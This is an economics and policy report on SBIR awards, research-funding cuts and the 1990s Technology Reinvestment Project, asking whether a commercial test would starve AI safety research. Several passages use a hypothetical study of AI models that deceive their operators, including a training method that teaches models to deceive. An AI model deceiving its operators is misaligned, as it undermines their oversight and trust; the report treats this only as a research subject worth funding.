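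Both kinds of competition used the same review process. The open award provided about $50,000 for three months, while the other award provided $150,000 for nine, but the open award had larger effects on most outcomes.

| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | Up 11.4 points | No significant effect |
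| Venture capital | Up 12 points | No significant effect |
| Patent | Up 8.9 points | Down, but only weakly significant |
| Another SBIR award | No effect | Up, but only weakly significant |

Howell and colleagues warn that their estimate of the effect on defence contracts is imprecise, though they are confident that open awards did better than conventional ones. The last row suggests that a conventional award mainly prepared firms to win more SBIR awards, an outcome officials regard as a failure.

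Firms that applied to open topics were more likely to have venture capital already and to be based in places such as Silicon Valley. That could have explained the whole result, so Howell and colleagues tested it in several ways. The differences in outcomes remained after they allowed for each firm's age, size and technology. Among conventional topics, the more loosely worded ones led to more patents. And among 507 firms that had applied to a conventional topic before trying an open one, winning the open award still raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points. Attracting different firms therefore probably explains only part of the result.

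Their main explanation is that open projects were dual-use. A typical open applicant was already developing a technology for private customers and used the award to look for a part of the Air Force that could use the technology too. The military often hadn't known that the technology existed or could be useful. Once a firm found an interested unit, it could hope for defence contracts much larger than the award, so it had a reason to invest more of its own money. It could also tell venture capitalists that a second, very large customer was interested. By contrast, a firm with a new aircraft coating has fewer other potential customers if the Air Force loses interest, and another SBIR award may be its best option.

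Howell and colleagues give the example of Anduril, a military technology company founded in 2017. It won its first government contract through an open topic in 2019 and had received at least $756 million in defence contracts by the end of 2023. The case illustrates how a company can move from an open topic to larger contracts, but it is weaker evidence of the grant's effect, because a company that grew so fast might well have won defence contracts without a small grant.

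Open topics remove one obstacle for AI safety research, because somebody can propose a study of deception without the Air Force asking for one first. But in this account, an open award works by adding a military buyer for a product that already has private buyers. The chatbot filter fits this pattern well, since its maker could adapt it for Air Force chatbots while still selling it to banks. The deception study would start with neither kind of buyer. Open topics may help even less at an agency that buys little of what it funds. The National Science Foundation makes all its SBIR awards through open topics, but winning firms can't usually expect it to become a large customer.

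### Patents by firms that won nothing

The effects described so far are all on the firms that received the money. The economist Adam Jaffe pointed out to the National Academies' committee that this leaves a gap, because the economic case for SBIR depends largely on benefits to others. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) measured some of those benefits for the Department of Energy's awards.

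Myers and Lanahan used the fact that some states add their own money to a federal SBIR award without a further competition, for reasons that have little to do with the project's quality. Two technologies can therefore receive the same federal funding while one gets extra state money, because more of its firms happen to be in a state that adds it. Myers and Lanahan compared later patents in such technologies, including patents by firms and inventors with no award.

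Myers and Lanahan found that for every patent by a grant recipient, spillovers led others to produce three more. About 60% of these spillovers stayed in the United States, and many were in technologies very different from those the grants targeted. In 2014 Howell suspected that spillovers were limited, because a Phase I award didn't lead to more citations of a firm's patents. Both results can be right, since Myers and Lanahan's method also captures influence that doesn't show up in citations.

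Under the earlier rule, a firm's share of the cost should equal the share of the benefit it captures. If all the patents were equally valuable, and the other inventors had spent nothing to produce theirs, the recipient would capture a quarter of the benefit and should pay a quarter of the cost. Firms pay half under a 100% match. These assumptions are too crude to set a match rate, but the calculation suggests that a 50% share may be too high even for research that passes a commercial test.

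The finding also weakens a simple contrast between commercial and public-spirited research. The energy firms had to show commercial promise, and other people still gained a great deal from their work. A commercially funded robustness tool could likewise teach something useful to AI developers who don't buy it. We can't tell from the energy data whether the deception study would benefit even more people per dollar.

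### When federal money falls

Cuts in public funding show more directly what happens to research that has to find private backers. In 2004 the US government cut the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's (DARPA's) spending on university computer science from $214 million to $123 million. One reason it gave was that companies were funding more university research. Babina, He and colleagues begin *Cutting the Innovation Engine* with this decision and ask how such cuts affect research in general.

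Babina and colleagues followed about 18,000 people on research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. They compared the change in output among people in narrow fields where federal funding suddenly fell by at least 40% with the change among researchers who never experienced such a cut. Funding often fell because the government had decided to spend more on another programme that year. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed similar paths without the cuts. They had done so before the cuts, and patents and start-ups in the wider economy didn't change when the cuts came, so a general decline of the affected fields is an unlikely explanation.

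The affected researchers lost about 14% of their total funding. Private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any, which made up for only part of the loss. The researchers published about 15% fewer papers, and papers in basic research fell by 26%. Their chance of being named on a patent in a given year roughly doubled, while their chance of founding or joining a new technology company fell by about 80%. Both chances were initially around one in 400.

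Babina and colleagues think ownership explains much of this pattern. Federal grants generally left researchers free to publish their results or start a company with them, whereas industry contracts gave the sponsor broad rights. Of the patents owned by private companies, more than 40% belonged to the company that had funded the research. The additional patents were also cited less than usual. Howell, a co-author, writes in her summary that private funders have reason to choose projects with fewer benefits to others.

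If the researchers behind the deception study lost a federal grant and an AI company offered to support them, this evidence suggests they might well carry on in some form. But they would probably publish less of their basic work, and the company might own any detection method they invented. This evidence is more relevant to the question of starvation than the SBIR studies are, although losing a grant is not the same as facing a commercial test. The researchers Babina and colleagues studied had less money overall as well as different funders, so the two effects can't be fully separated. Babina and colleagues also counted papers through PubMed, which mainly covers biomedical research and includes little computer science.

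An older and larger cut had similar effects. Gross's *Retreating from Science* studies the US military's withdrawal from university research, which it had cut funding for by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. Young scientists with military funding became more likely than their peers to leave universities, many of them for industry, and some patented more. Innovation that drew on science eventually declined in the affected technologies. In the areas most exposed to the cuts, defence patents that drew on science rose at first and then fell for a long time, so an evaluation that covered only the first few years could have concluded that the cuts helped.

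### The cost of changing topic

A commercial test would do less harm if researchers could switch to saleable topics while it applied and switch back afterwards. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, finds that switching topics is expensive. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, sometimes invites applications on a topic it chooses. Myers looked at which scientists responded, how much money was on offer, and how closely each topic matched their earlier work.

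A grant's similarity to a scientist's earlier work affected applications far more than the money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had an effect on applications roughly 100 times larger than being at the 80th percentile. The abstract of an early version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), reports that a funder had to offer four times as much money, or about $1 million more a year, to change a scientist's direction by one standard deviation. Myers called a change of that size small in qualitative terms.

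A researcher who studies deception is therefore unlikely to start building chatbot filters because an SBIR award is available for one. More probably, that researcher won't apply, and a firm that already builds filters will. The test would then change who receives public money more than what any individual studies. This change might also be hard to undo, because researchers who had moved into other fields would be costly to bring back. Babina and colleagues did observe researchers changing what they produced after a cut, but researchers can shift from papers to patents without changing subject.

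Switching may cost less in AI safety than in medicine, since many projects need computers and access to a model but no specialized laboratory. Myers also reports that the scientists who pursued targeted grants seem to have been more productive, perhaps by enough to outweigh the extra expense of choosing the topic. A public call for research on deception might also attract strong applicants, as long as enough of them already worked on something close to it.

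### Research that pays off late

Commercial funders may also avoid a project because its sales lie too far in the future. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research*, looked for this problem in cancer drugs. To show that a drug prolongs life, a company has to follow patients until it can see a difference in survival, which usually takes longer for early-stage cancer or prevention than for late-stage cancer. Budish and colleagues found that private companies' research is distorted away from the slower projects, and that the resulting loss in years of life appears to be large.

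Budish and colleagues suggest two causes. Companies may be more impatient than society ought to be, and a patent's fixed term keeps running during the trial. A company that starts with 20 years of protection has 17 years of protected sales left after a three-year trial and five after a 15-year trial. Some preference for short trials would be sensible anyway because they cost less, so the amount of cancer research of each kind doesn't by itself prove a distortion. They rely on several kinds of evidence together.

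The point about patents probably matters less for AI safety, where a finding about how models behave may not be patentable at all, but impatience could matter a great deal. Research on how deception might arise in models more capable than today's resembles cancer prevention because its main users would appear only when those models do, whereas the filter can go on sale next year.

Budish and colleagues consider surrogate endpoints as one remedy. These are early measurements used in place of survival so that a trial can end sooner. A trusted test for deception might do something similar for AI safety. A developer could show customers an improved score without waiting years to see whether a disaster occurred, so some slow research might find a market. But somebody would first have to establish that the test predicted real behaviour, and that work involves the same long wait and also lacks a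 buyer. Budish and colleagues also analyse public subsidies for long-term research, which are roughly the opposite of requiring research to be commercially viable.

### What the outcome measures leave out

Suppose a small company wins an SBIR award for the deception study, discovers that a common training method teaches models to deceive, and publishes everything. AI developers abandon the method, but the company signs no contract, files no patent and attracts no investor. In the energy and Air Force studies, the company would count the same as one that spent the award and learned nothing. Myers and Lanahan's approach might detect a small part of the benefit, but only if other developers patented something as a result.

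Howell and colleagues use later defence contracts as a measure of success. They argue that work done under SBIR is of no use to the military unless a contract outside SBIR follows, because the technology has no other way into operations. This is convincing for an aircraft coating, which somebody has to manufacture, but much less so for a report that an AI model deceives its operators, since the Air Force could act on the report by not buying the model. The measure can also overstate success, because it counts any later defence contract the firm receives, even for a different technology.

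The studies cover only firms that thought they had a chance of winning, even among the narrow losers. They leave out projects that never entered the competition, including any from the universities and non-profit institutes that SBIR excludes. Researchers who could apply through a company may also decide against it, since according to Howell an application can take one or two employees two months of full-time work. Those who have read the criteria and have no customer to name have good reason not to spend that time.

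The studies also do not isolate the effect of the commercial test. Winners and losers in each competition faced the same criteria, so the difference between them shows the effect of the money. The comparison of open and conventional topics has the same limit, because Air Force evaluators scored both kinds of proposal on technology, team and commercialization. An agency could measure the test's effect by dropping the commercialization score in some randomly chosen competitions and seeing whether different projects won.

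Part of the answer might already be in the Air Force's records, which could show how many safety proposals lost on their commercialization score alone. Evaluators add the three scores, and applicants above a certain total win. Howell and colleagues report that 81% of applicants had at least one score out of line with the result, as when a loser outscored the weakest winner on one criterion. A proposal can therefore win despite a poor commercialization score if its other scores are high enough. Losing applications are confidential, so the agency would have to do the count itself or give researchers access, as it did for this study.

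## What records of small-business awards show about finding a buyer

Losing SBIR applications are confidential, but SBA publishes a database of the winners and requires them to report later sales and investment. In principle, these records could show how often publicly funded research finds a buyer, and whether that happens more often when the firm chooses the problem or when the agency does.

### Missing sales reports

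In fiscal 2024, 11 agencies awarded $4.4 billion through SBIR and STTR, split almost equally between open and conventional topics. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in a September 2026 review that firms had filed the required commercialization reports for less than half of their earlier awards. The government therefore can't tell which kind of topic produces more sales.

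Agencies are partly to blame, since some don't tell applicants about the requirement or check that they have met it. The requirement is also fairly light. According to SBA's *Performance Benchmark Requirements* (2023), a firm with a Phase II award must update its record when that award ends and when it applies for another. Annual updates after that are voluntary. A firm that never applies again can make its first sale three years after its award ends and not report it, so the records are especially likely to miss research that takes a long time to find a user.

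Better compliance would not be enough. SBA officials told GAO that they wouldn't consider the data reliable enough without verification, and suggested adding revenue figures from the Internal Revenue Service. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the SBIR Program* (2008) had already warned that firms report their own success, and that older winners are hard to reach because small companies close, merge or lose the staff who remember the award.

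GAO's 2025 review also describes gaps in the records of the government's own purchases, which should be easier to trace. Agencies can mark a contract as Phase III in the federal procurement database, but they don't have to. The database also omits the Phase I and II awards that five agencies make as grants or cooperative agreements. If the Air Force bought a tool for testing the robustness of AI models, the purchase might look like any other software contract.

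### Comparing open and conventional topics

Even with perfect sales data, open and conventional topics would be hard to compare, because SBA had not defined either term when GAO examined them in 2025 and each agency used its own interpretation. GAO scored 999 topics from fiscal 2023 by how narrowly they specified the problem, the technology and its stage of development. At three agencies, more than a third of the conventional topics were as broad as open topics elsewhere. One conventional topic at the Department of Energy covered any technology that could help reduce carbon emissions. More than half of the Department of Defense's open topics were somewhat narrow. SBA agreed to define both terms.

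The agencies also differ in which kind of award they make. NSF and the Departments of Agriculture, Commerce and Education made only open awards in fiscal 2023. NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Departments of Homeland Security and Transportation made only conventional ones. Comparing all open awards with all conventional awards would therefore partly mean comparing agencies, such as NSF and NASA.

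Only Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services used both conventional and open awards. GAO had no reliable sales data, so it checked how many of these agencies' Phase I awards from fiscal 2019 to 2021 had led to Phase II by 2023. Conventional awards led to Phase II more often at Defense, open awards did so more often at Energy, and Health and Human Services showed no significant difference, so GAO drew no general conclusion. Progress to Phase II is weak evidence of a buyer because SBIR pays for both phases. At the Air Force, open awards led to more defence contracts outside SBIR, which is much closer to the aim of a commercial test.

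GAO also interviewed representatives of 22 randomly selected small businesses. Some liked broad topics because they could propose technology that the agency hadn't thought of. But firms without an identified customer or a relationship with an agency may find it harder to succeed under a broad topic. A narrow topic can be a sign that a potential customer already exists, which helps when the firm tries to sell.

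Open topics have a drawback for AI safety research, because a company that proposed the deception study under one would have to find an interested official on its own. Many of the representatives said talking to an agency contact before applying helped them judge whether their technology was suitable. A few had written to such contacts and received no reply.

Open-topic proposals are also less likely to be funded. Defense funded 16% of open proposals and 24% of conventional ones. The rates were 17% and 31% at Energy, and 19% and 28% at Health and Human Services. Officials at Defense and Energy said one reason is that open proposals don't always match the agency's priorities. The figures don't show how often proposals were rejected because they lacked a customer.

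### A few projects make most of the sales

An older SBA survey, which the National Academies used to plan their own SBIR research, shows how uneven sales can be. Of the 1,310 projects that responded, 868 had no sales. Fifty-five had sales of more than $5 million each and together accounted for 76% of total sales. One of them had sold more than $240 million.

The survey got responses for only a little over a third of its projects, and some of the 868 may have sold something later. Still, projects usually had no sales, so a safety project that never found a customer would not look unusual in such records. Its sales figure would not show whether it had failed or had produced a finding that everyone used for free.

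Because of this unevenness, the average for a whole group of awards could also fall sharply if a single very successful firm doesn't file its report. More than half of the required reports are missing, so comparing open and conventional topics is risky.

### What the benchmarks reward

The government uses its sales data to decide whether frequent winners can keep applying, even though the data are poor. The standards have changed twice since 2013, and the revenue test in SBA's September 2026 notice replaces the 2013 commercialization benchmark.

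| Standard | Firms it covers | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I to Phase II, 2013 | 21 or more Phase I awards in five years | One Phase II award for every four Phase I awards |
| Phase I to Phase II, 2022 law | 51 or more Phase I awards in five years | One Phase II award for every two Phase I awards |
| Commercialization, 2013 | 16 or more Phase II awards in ten years | Average of $100,000 in sales or investment per Phase II award, or 15 patents per 100 awards |
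| Commercialization, 2022 law | 51 or more Phase II awards in ten years | Average of $250,000 in sales and investment per Phase II award |
| Commercialization, 2022 law | 101 or more Phase II awards in ten years | Average of $450,000 in sales and investment per Phase II award |
| Revenue, 2026 notice | More than 25 Phase II awards in five years | 33% of revenue from outside Phases I and II, rising to 50% in 2028 |

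A firm that fails only the 2022 standards does not face the one-year ban on new proposals, but each agency may give it no more than 20 new awards that year, counting Phase I awards and those that skip straight to Phase II.

A firm could meet the first standard, which SBA calls a "transition rate", by winning more SBIR money for research that reviewers like, even if nobody ever uses it. SBA divides a firm's Phase II awards by its Phase I awards, without checking whether they belong to the same projects. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) points out that the rate can exceed 100%, because a firm can win two Phase II awards for one project.

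The 2013 commercialization benchmark did measure results. In one of SBA's examples, a company's 20 Phase II awards led to $1.9 million in sales and investment and three patents. Its average of $95,000 per award is too low, but it passes because its patents equal 15% of its awards, which is the minimum. Another company, with 30 awards, $2.5 million and three patents, fails on both counts.

Because the benchmark used an average, one success could make up for many projects without sales. The second company needed $3 million in total, and a single product could have brought in all of it. A frequent winner could therefore do some research without a buyer if it also had something that sold. Patents also helped a company pass, but publications did not, so publishing three widely used studies of deception in AI models would not have helped.

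The 2022 law is harder on firms whose only customer is the government. Patents and federally funded sales no longer count. Under the 2013 benchmark, a firm with 50 Phase II awards needed $5 million in sales and investment, but under the new law a firm with 51 needs $12.75 million, all from private sources. Excluding federally funded sales conflicts with SBIR's official definition of commercialization, which includes use by the government.

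The revenue test moves back towards that definition because it counts Phase III awards and other government contracts. Jerry Coughter, writing for the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, considers counting them necessary for defence contractors, who often reach the market through government procurement. The outside revenue also no longer has to come from research that SBIR paid for. A company could earn half its revenue by selling ordinary software to banks and use its SBIR awards for safety studies that nobody would buy. It would still have to persuade reviewers of each project's commercial potential, but the studies' lack of sales would not count against it later.

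These rules directly affect very few companies. Coughter found only 27 firms with more than 25 Phase II awards between 2021 and 2025, and doesn't know how many of them would pass the revenue test. Enforcement has also been patchy. GAO reported in 2018 that poor data had kept agencies from measuring firms accurately against the benchmarks. By then, according to HSToday's *GAO Says Assessments of Small-Business Progress in Commercializing Technologies Lacking*, officials had applied the commercialization benchmark only once, in 2014, when 12 firms failed it. SBA sends Congress a confidential list of the firms that fail, so outsiders can't check what kind of research those firms were doing.

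The benchmarks exist because of a suspicion that some companies live on SBIR awards without producing anything useful. A National Academies committee tested part of this suspicion at the Department of Defense, using the text of project abstracts to match Phase II awards to the Phase I awards that led to them. Between fiscal 2012 and 2018, about 60% of Phase I awards to the most frequent winners led to Phase II, compared with 45% to 50% for other firms. Both rates fell sharply in the next two years.

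Favouritism is one possible explanation, but at least one part of the department removes firms' names and award histories before review. Another is practice at writing proposals, which would help a firm even under blind review. The committee also found that these firms often come from states with little venture capital, and concluded that limiting their awards might harm defence innovation. If so, some useful research depends on companies that return to SBIR repeatedly because private investors aren't available. A company specialising in AI safety research for the government might well be in that position.

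### Different buyers at different agencies

Cohen, Feldman and Stern (2026), in *Nurturing America's Seed Fund*, summarise the National Academies' recent reviews of SBIR and STTR at five agencies. They took part in those reviews, so their favourable verdict on the programmes isn't independent. Their account is still useful for showing how much the meaning of commercialization varies.

The Department of Defense can itself be a customer. Firms in its programmes receive more than $4 of other defence money for every SBIR or STTR dollar, and past participants make up nearly a third of the defence research base. The buyer may be hard to identify from outside, because a large contractor might acquire the small firm, hire it as a subcontractor or build its technology into a bigger system.

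The $4 figure doesn't show what the awards caused, since some firms would have won defence contracts anyway. It is also a ratio for the whole group, which makes it a poor guide to the typical firm. If ten companies each receive $1 million from SBIR and one of them later wins a $40 million contract, the group has attracted $4 for every SBIR dollar, even though the other nine companies have found no buyer.

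At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), commercialization may mean clinical trials or clearance from the Food and Drug Administration to sell a drug or device. About a third of the firms receive that clearance or a trademark after an award. Per dollar, NIH's small-business awards lead to about as many patents and clinical studies as its main research grants, which scientists can win without naming a customer. This is one of the few comparisons between public funding with a commercial test and public funding without one, and it suggests that the test doesn't have to reduce these two kinds of output. But neither measure captures unpatented basic discoveries that other scientists use, which a commercial test would be expected to reduce the most.

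The NIH route also shows how regulation can create a customer for safety research. A company has to prove that a new drug is safe before selling it, so it has a reason to pay for trials. If AI developers needed similar evidence before releasing a model, they would have a reason to buy evaluations. They would still have little reason to pay for an open study of how deception arises, unless a regulator asked for that too.

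Firms funded by NSF tend to look for venture capital, a buyer for the whole company or a stock-market listing. Many later win awards from other agencies, including the Defense Department and NIH, so a start-up could develop a robustness tool with NSF money and then look for a military user. Firms funded by the Energy Department face few private buyers and long development times, while those funded by NASA often aim to get their technology into a particular aerospace system.

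Cohen and colleagues warn against judging the programmes by any single measure. Counting only private sales would miss technology that the military adopts through further research contracts, and counting only venture capital would undervalue projects that take too long for investors. Other benefits may not appear in a firm's accounts. GAO's 2025 review cites an earlier National Academies report, which found that firms apply what they learned to other work, researchers take it to new employers, and publications spread it to other companies.

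An evaluation that counted all these benefits could credit the deception study for its publications, but too late to help its researchers get funded. Reviewers must still consider commercial potential when they choose projects. Cohen and colleagues say the hardest stage often comes after Phase II, when a firm has to find a customer, an investor or some other route into use. They want agencies to improve those routes.

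### Looking for AI safety among the awards

None of these totals separates AI safety research from other work. The firms GAO interviewed had used awards to develop AI-based applications, among other things, but that term could describe either a chatbot or a method for finding a chatbot's hidden flaws. To count safety projects, someone would have to read the award abstracts, or search them as the National Academies' committee did when it matched projects between phases.

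A keyword search alone would return unrelated projects and could easily miss safety research described as product development. An abstract about a "robust" drone may concern its behaviour in high winds, and "monitoring" may refer to a pipeline. A company studying when a medical model gives false explanations might present the work as a feature that hospitals will pay for. After identifying the safety projects, someone would still have to trace each one's later contracts and investment through the same incomplete records.

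A careful count would probably find more tools with an obvious user, such as a test of whether hostile images can fool a military drone, than projects in alignment theory. But according to GAO, some agencies also use the programmes for research that should help the American public at large, such as technology to monitor air pollution remotely or detect pathogens in real time. The Department of Homeland Security also names first responders among its typical customers. A test that warns hospitals about unsafe AI models could fit this pattern. However, each of these examples is a technology that a firm can build and deliver and that somebody can operate. It is harder to see who the customer would be for a general finding about why models deceive people.

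Even a complete count of safety awards would leave out the proposals that lost. The Departments of Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services received nearly 25,000 proposals in fiscal 2023 and made about 5,100 awards. The published totals don't show how many of the almost 20,000 losing proposals concerned AI safety or what reviewers disliked about them. Applicants may not know why they lost either. One part of an agency gave firms only one or two generic sentences on each of its three evaluation criteria, so a company that lost because it had no customer might conclude that reviewers doubted its science.

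Suppose the count found fifty awards for robustness tools and none for alignment theory. Reviewers might have rejected the theorists for lack of a buyer, or the theorists might have read the rules and never applied. They might also have had university grants and no interest in starting a company, in which case the commercial test would not have hindered their work. The award records would look the same in all three cases. Distinguishing them would require asking alignment researchers whether they had considered applying, what stopped them, and whether they did the work with other money.

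## The US dual-use programme of the 1990s and what became of its projects

The Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP), a US defence programme of the 1990s, provided about $1 billion for dual-use technology. An ordinary SBIR award doesn't require a firm to put up its own money, but most TRP funding went to teams that had to pay at least half the cost and show that they could soon manage without federal money. The TRP was the largest dual-use effort the Department of Defense had attempted, and its projects show what kinds of research can pass a strict commercial test.

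### Supporters with different aims

The end of the Cold War left the United States with more defence industry than it needed. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that budget cuts would eliminate 1.4 million of the country's 5.5 million defence-related jobs between 1992 and 1998 (reported in Schmidt, 1993, *The Technology Reinvestment Project*).

Commercial companies had also overtaken military suppliers in electronics. The Department of Defense bought 72% of the US industry's integrated circuits in 1965, but its share of the market had fallen to between 1% and 3% by 1995, according to the DARPA-funded *Dual Use Research Project Report* (1996) from the Potomac Institute, a non-profit policy research organisation. The military was paying $10 for computer chips almost identical to ones sold commercially for $1, according to the White House's *Second to None* (1995).

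Congress approved the TRP in 1992, near the end of the first Bush administration, which resisted implementing it. President Clinton launched it in March 1993. DARPA, then called ARPA, managed it jointly with five civilian agencies.

Jay Stowsky's *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997) describes who supported the Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP). Some businesses wanted help against foreign competitors, and defence researchers feared depending on foreign suppliers. A group of Democrats wanted their party to care more about investment and growth. Unions and peace groups hoped the programme would save manufacturing jobs and redirect some of the money that had been spent on the Cold War. Clinton encouraged their hopes by calling it "Operation Restore Jobs". Less than two years later, the White House insisted that the TRP's customer was the Pentagon and that its purpose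 was not to move defence firms and workers into civilian production.

The officials who designed the TRP were more worried about repeating an earlier failure. In the 1980s the Pentagon had run dual-use programmes on fast integrated circuits and advanced computing. Both drifted towards purely military products, and some manufacturers built separate production lines for the military versions. The designers therefore wrote rules to keep TRP projects close to the commercial market.

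### What applicants had to show

Applicants had to compete in teams that combined defence firms with commercial companies, universities or national laboratories. Commercial partners were meant to teach defence contractors about marketing and low-cost production. Universities could take part directly, which SBIR does not allow, so the researchers behind the deception study could have joined a team. About a third of the participants in successful development projects came from outside industry.

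Applicants in the 1993 competition also had to show evidence that the technology would be commercially sustained within five years without further federal funding. The chatbot filter could have met this condition, perhaps easily, but the deception study could not have.

Teams also had to pay at least half the cost of their project. On average they raised $1.33 of non-federal money for each federal dollar, or 57% of the total. The White House regarded a company's willingness to pay, rather than its written proposal, as the most convincing test of a technology's commercial potential.

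The required share was sometimes a weaker test of private commitment than it looked. Schmidt noted that some recipients could count other federal funds towards their share, though programme managers planned to favour proposals backed by the applicant's own cash. From 1994, small firms could count SBIR grants towards theirs. They also had up to 120 days after winning an award to find the money.

Despite these conditions, the first competition attracted 2,850 proposals for a total of $8.5 billion in funding. The government awarded $605 million to 212 projects. It funded every proposal that reviewers had "highly recommended" but ran out of money for many that they had "recommended".

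The awards were also large enough for serious research. They averaged about $5.8 million before matching funds, so their size would not have been the obstacle it is under SBIR.

### Whether industry would have paid anyway

Because the money came from the defence budget, DARPA had to justify each project by its military value. According to Stowsky, the easiest way to do this was to argue that industry would not have made the investment "but for" the federal grant. This is a reasonable test of additionality, but it caused problems whichever kind of project DARPA chose.

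Companies were least likely to pay for features that only soldiers needed. The government was trying to create an American flat-panel display industry, and ran some of the projects through the TRP. The effort required screens that worked in desert heat and Arctic cold, were readable in sunlight and in night combat, and came in unusual sizes. Industry was very unlikely to develop all this alone, so the projects did well on the "but for" test. But civilian customers had no obvious reason to buy such screens, and Stowsky feared that the effort would create another subsidised industry with only military customers.

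If DARPA instead chose a project with an attractive civilian market, critics could say that companies would have done it anyway. A Californian electric-vehicle consortium, for example, already had support from the state government and several large companies when it won TRP awards. Stowsky considered this charge almost impossible to refute, since nobody could prove what a company would have done without the grant. Many recipients volunteered that the grant had only sped up an investment they were already planning.

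The best projects for a matching grant lay between these extremes, and infrared sensors may have been one. The military's night-vision sensors needed expensive cooling, so most soldiers went without them. Uncooled sensors promised to be much cheaper, but companies sold only 6,000 to 10,000 infrared devices of all kinds a year and planned to cut their research unless they could expect wider sales. The White House thought that firefighters, drivers and other civilians might eventually buy as many as 100,000 a year. The TRP supported three teams with different technical approaches. The White House gave these figures while defending its own programme. If this account is right, the companies, like the firm with the robustness tool, wanted the sensors but not enough to pay the whole cost.

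The Potomac Institute's panel of retired officers and industry experts heard a more favourable account from recipients than Stowsky did. Most of the teams in its case studies and questionnaires indicated that they would not have undertaken their projects, at least on the same scale, without the government. Recipients had an obvious reason to tell a DARPA-funded panel this, but the two accounts are compatible if the grants mainly made projects larger or faster. The White House similarly reported that a number of losing teams planned to go ahead without federal money, but on a smaller scale or with less benefit to the military.

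Speed can be worth paying for, because a robustness tool that arrives two years early can protect the users of every model that companies release in the meantime. Stowsky thought faster development was a stronger justification for the TRP than the "but for" test, although he added that a country can sometimes gain by letting foreigners pay for the first version of a technology. The case for speed gives little support for funding the deception study, because a grant cannot speed up a company's research if no company plans to do it.

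Schmidt warned in 1993 that it would be very hard to separate the effect of federal support from other influences on the results, but urged managers to try. The first competition had left a large group of "recommended" proposals without grants. An economist could have gathered better evidence by using these proposals for a comparison like Howell's and counting how many of the losing projects went ahead. The Potomac Institute's main review of the TRP looked only at projects that had won.

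### The return to military needs

Members of Congress soon began to ask what the military was getting from the programme. DARPA could not easily answer, because it had judged proposals against the programme's legal objectives as a group, without recording which objective each project served. *Technology Reinvestment Project* (Cooper, 1995), testimony for GAO, therefore examined 11 randomly selected projects. Six directly addressed a specific military need, such as a light generator for use in remote areas. The other five offered indirect benefits, by lowering the military's costs through a larger commercial market or by preserving part of the defence industry. The sample was small, so the split for the whole programme could easily have been quite different.

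One of the five projects shows how commercial success could conflict with the programme's purpose. Hi-Shear, a small Californian company that made military detonators, received a grant to adapt its explosive technology for tools that firefighters would use to free people trapped in cars and collapsed buildings. The work would also keep the company's explosives experts employed until the military needed them again. Hi-Shear decided that a different technology was better for one of the tools, and DARPA then cut the project's funding by $254,000 because the change undermined the military reason for the grant. By then, the company was making and selling two metal-cutting tools, with 32,000 American fire departments as potential customers.

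The Potomac Institute's panel also found that most of the projects it studied cited a military need, but that the need had seldom come from the people who would use the technology in the field. Companies could name a plausible government user without having talked to one. The panel wanted teams to work with military users from early on, and military needs to determine the choice of projects.

In September 1994 Congress also required the armed services to take full part in choosing research areas and evaluating proposals. In April 1995, after the Republicans had won control of Congress, it added requirements that the services hold a majority on selection panels and that the Pentagon explain which military need each new project addressed. DARPA cut the number of research areas from 13 to 8 and, in six of them, paired its own managers with military representatives.

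DARPA also stopped inviting two kinds of project that produced little for the military to buy. One spread better manufacturing methods among small firms, and the other improved the teaching of engineering. Together they had accounted for $293 million of the programme's $1.14 billion, by the Potomac Institute's figures. Their benefits were spread widely, like those of much safety research, but they were dropped because Congress doubted their military relevance, not because they lacked private customers. The manufacturing work survived because the Commerce Department considered it part of its job and took over support for it. Congress later expanded the department's network of advice centres.

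The TRP ended with fiscal 1996, and a smaller programme with a clearer military purpose replaced it. Stowsky explains that few of the TRP's original supporters were left to defend it. Unions and peace groups had lost interest because the programme did not quickly replace defence jobs. Contractors disliked competing with commercial firms for grants, and many companies preferred the larger tax breaks that Republicans were offering. Because the TRP awarded grants through fair competition, members of Congress had few local projects to protect. The flat-panel initiative survived, though with less money, because a specific industry lobbied for it. AI safety research may have the same weakness if its benefits are spread among people who do not organise to defend its funding.

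### Conflicting verdicts

The most favourable figures come from a 1999 Potomac Institute review of 112 of the TRP's 133 technology development projects, summarised in SSTI's *TRP Review Finds Benefits*. One third of the technologies moved into military use, compared with an estimated 18% for ordinary defence research contracts. One third were already on the commercial market, and the reviewers expected another 61% to follow soon. The programme's business-like methods appealed to 93% of the companies and teams.

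The comparison between the TRP's 33% and the 18% is much weaker than it looks. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001), another Potomac Institute study for DARPA, compares the TRP with research on how companies develop commercial products. In that research, 11% of "significant" developments and 25% of "major" ones succeeded. Richardson placed the TRP's projects between these two stages and concluded that a success rate of 18% to 25% would be normal. The 18% in the earlier review probably has the same origin. If so, it describes products that companies tried to sell and is not a measured rate for military research without a commercial test. Richardson also calls the 33% a projection, so it may include technologies that had not yet reached the military.

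A comparison in the same study points the other way. Of 18 projects that DARPA began in 1991, before the TRP existed, 12 led to military use. Half of the 18 were either consortia or efforts to insert a technology into existing systems, which made success more likely. Of the other nine, five (56%) succeeded, still well above the TRP's 33%. The samples are very small, the 1991 projects had almost ten years to find a user, and Richardson acknowledges that the institute looked unusually hard for their successes. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the commercial test reduced military use, but it makes it difficult to maintain that the test nearly doubled it.

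The reviewers forecast that 94% of the projects would reach the market, but products that reach the market can still sell poorly. In the product research that Richardson cites, only 59% of the products that companies launched were successful.

The National Commission for Economic Conversion and Disarmament was much more critical. Greg Bischak, an economist and member of the commission, reports in Foreign Policy In Focus that its research found a substantial majority of projects across the Pentagon's dual-use programmes to be strongly oriented towards military production. He estimates that only 20% of the $1.4 billion spent on the TRP and its successor between 1993 and 1997 helped convert defence industry to civilian work.

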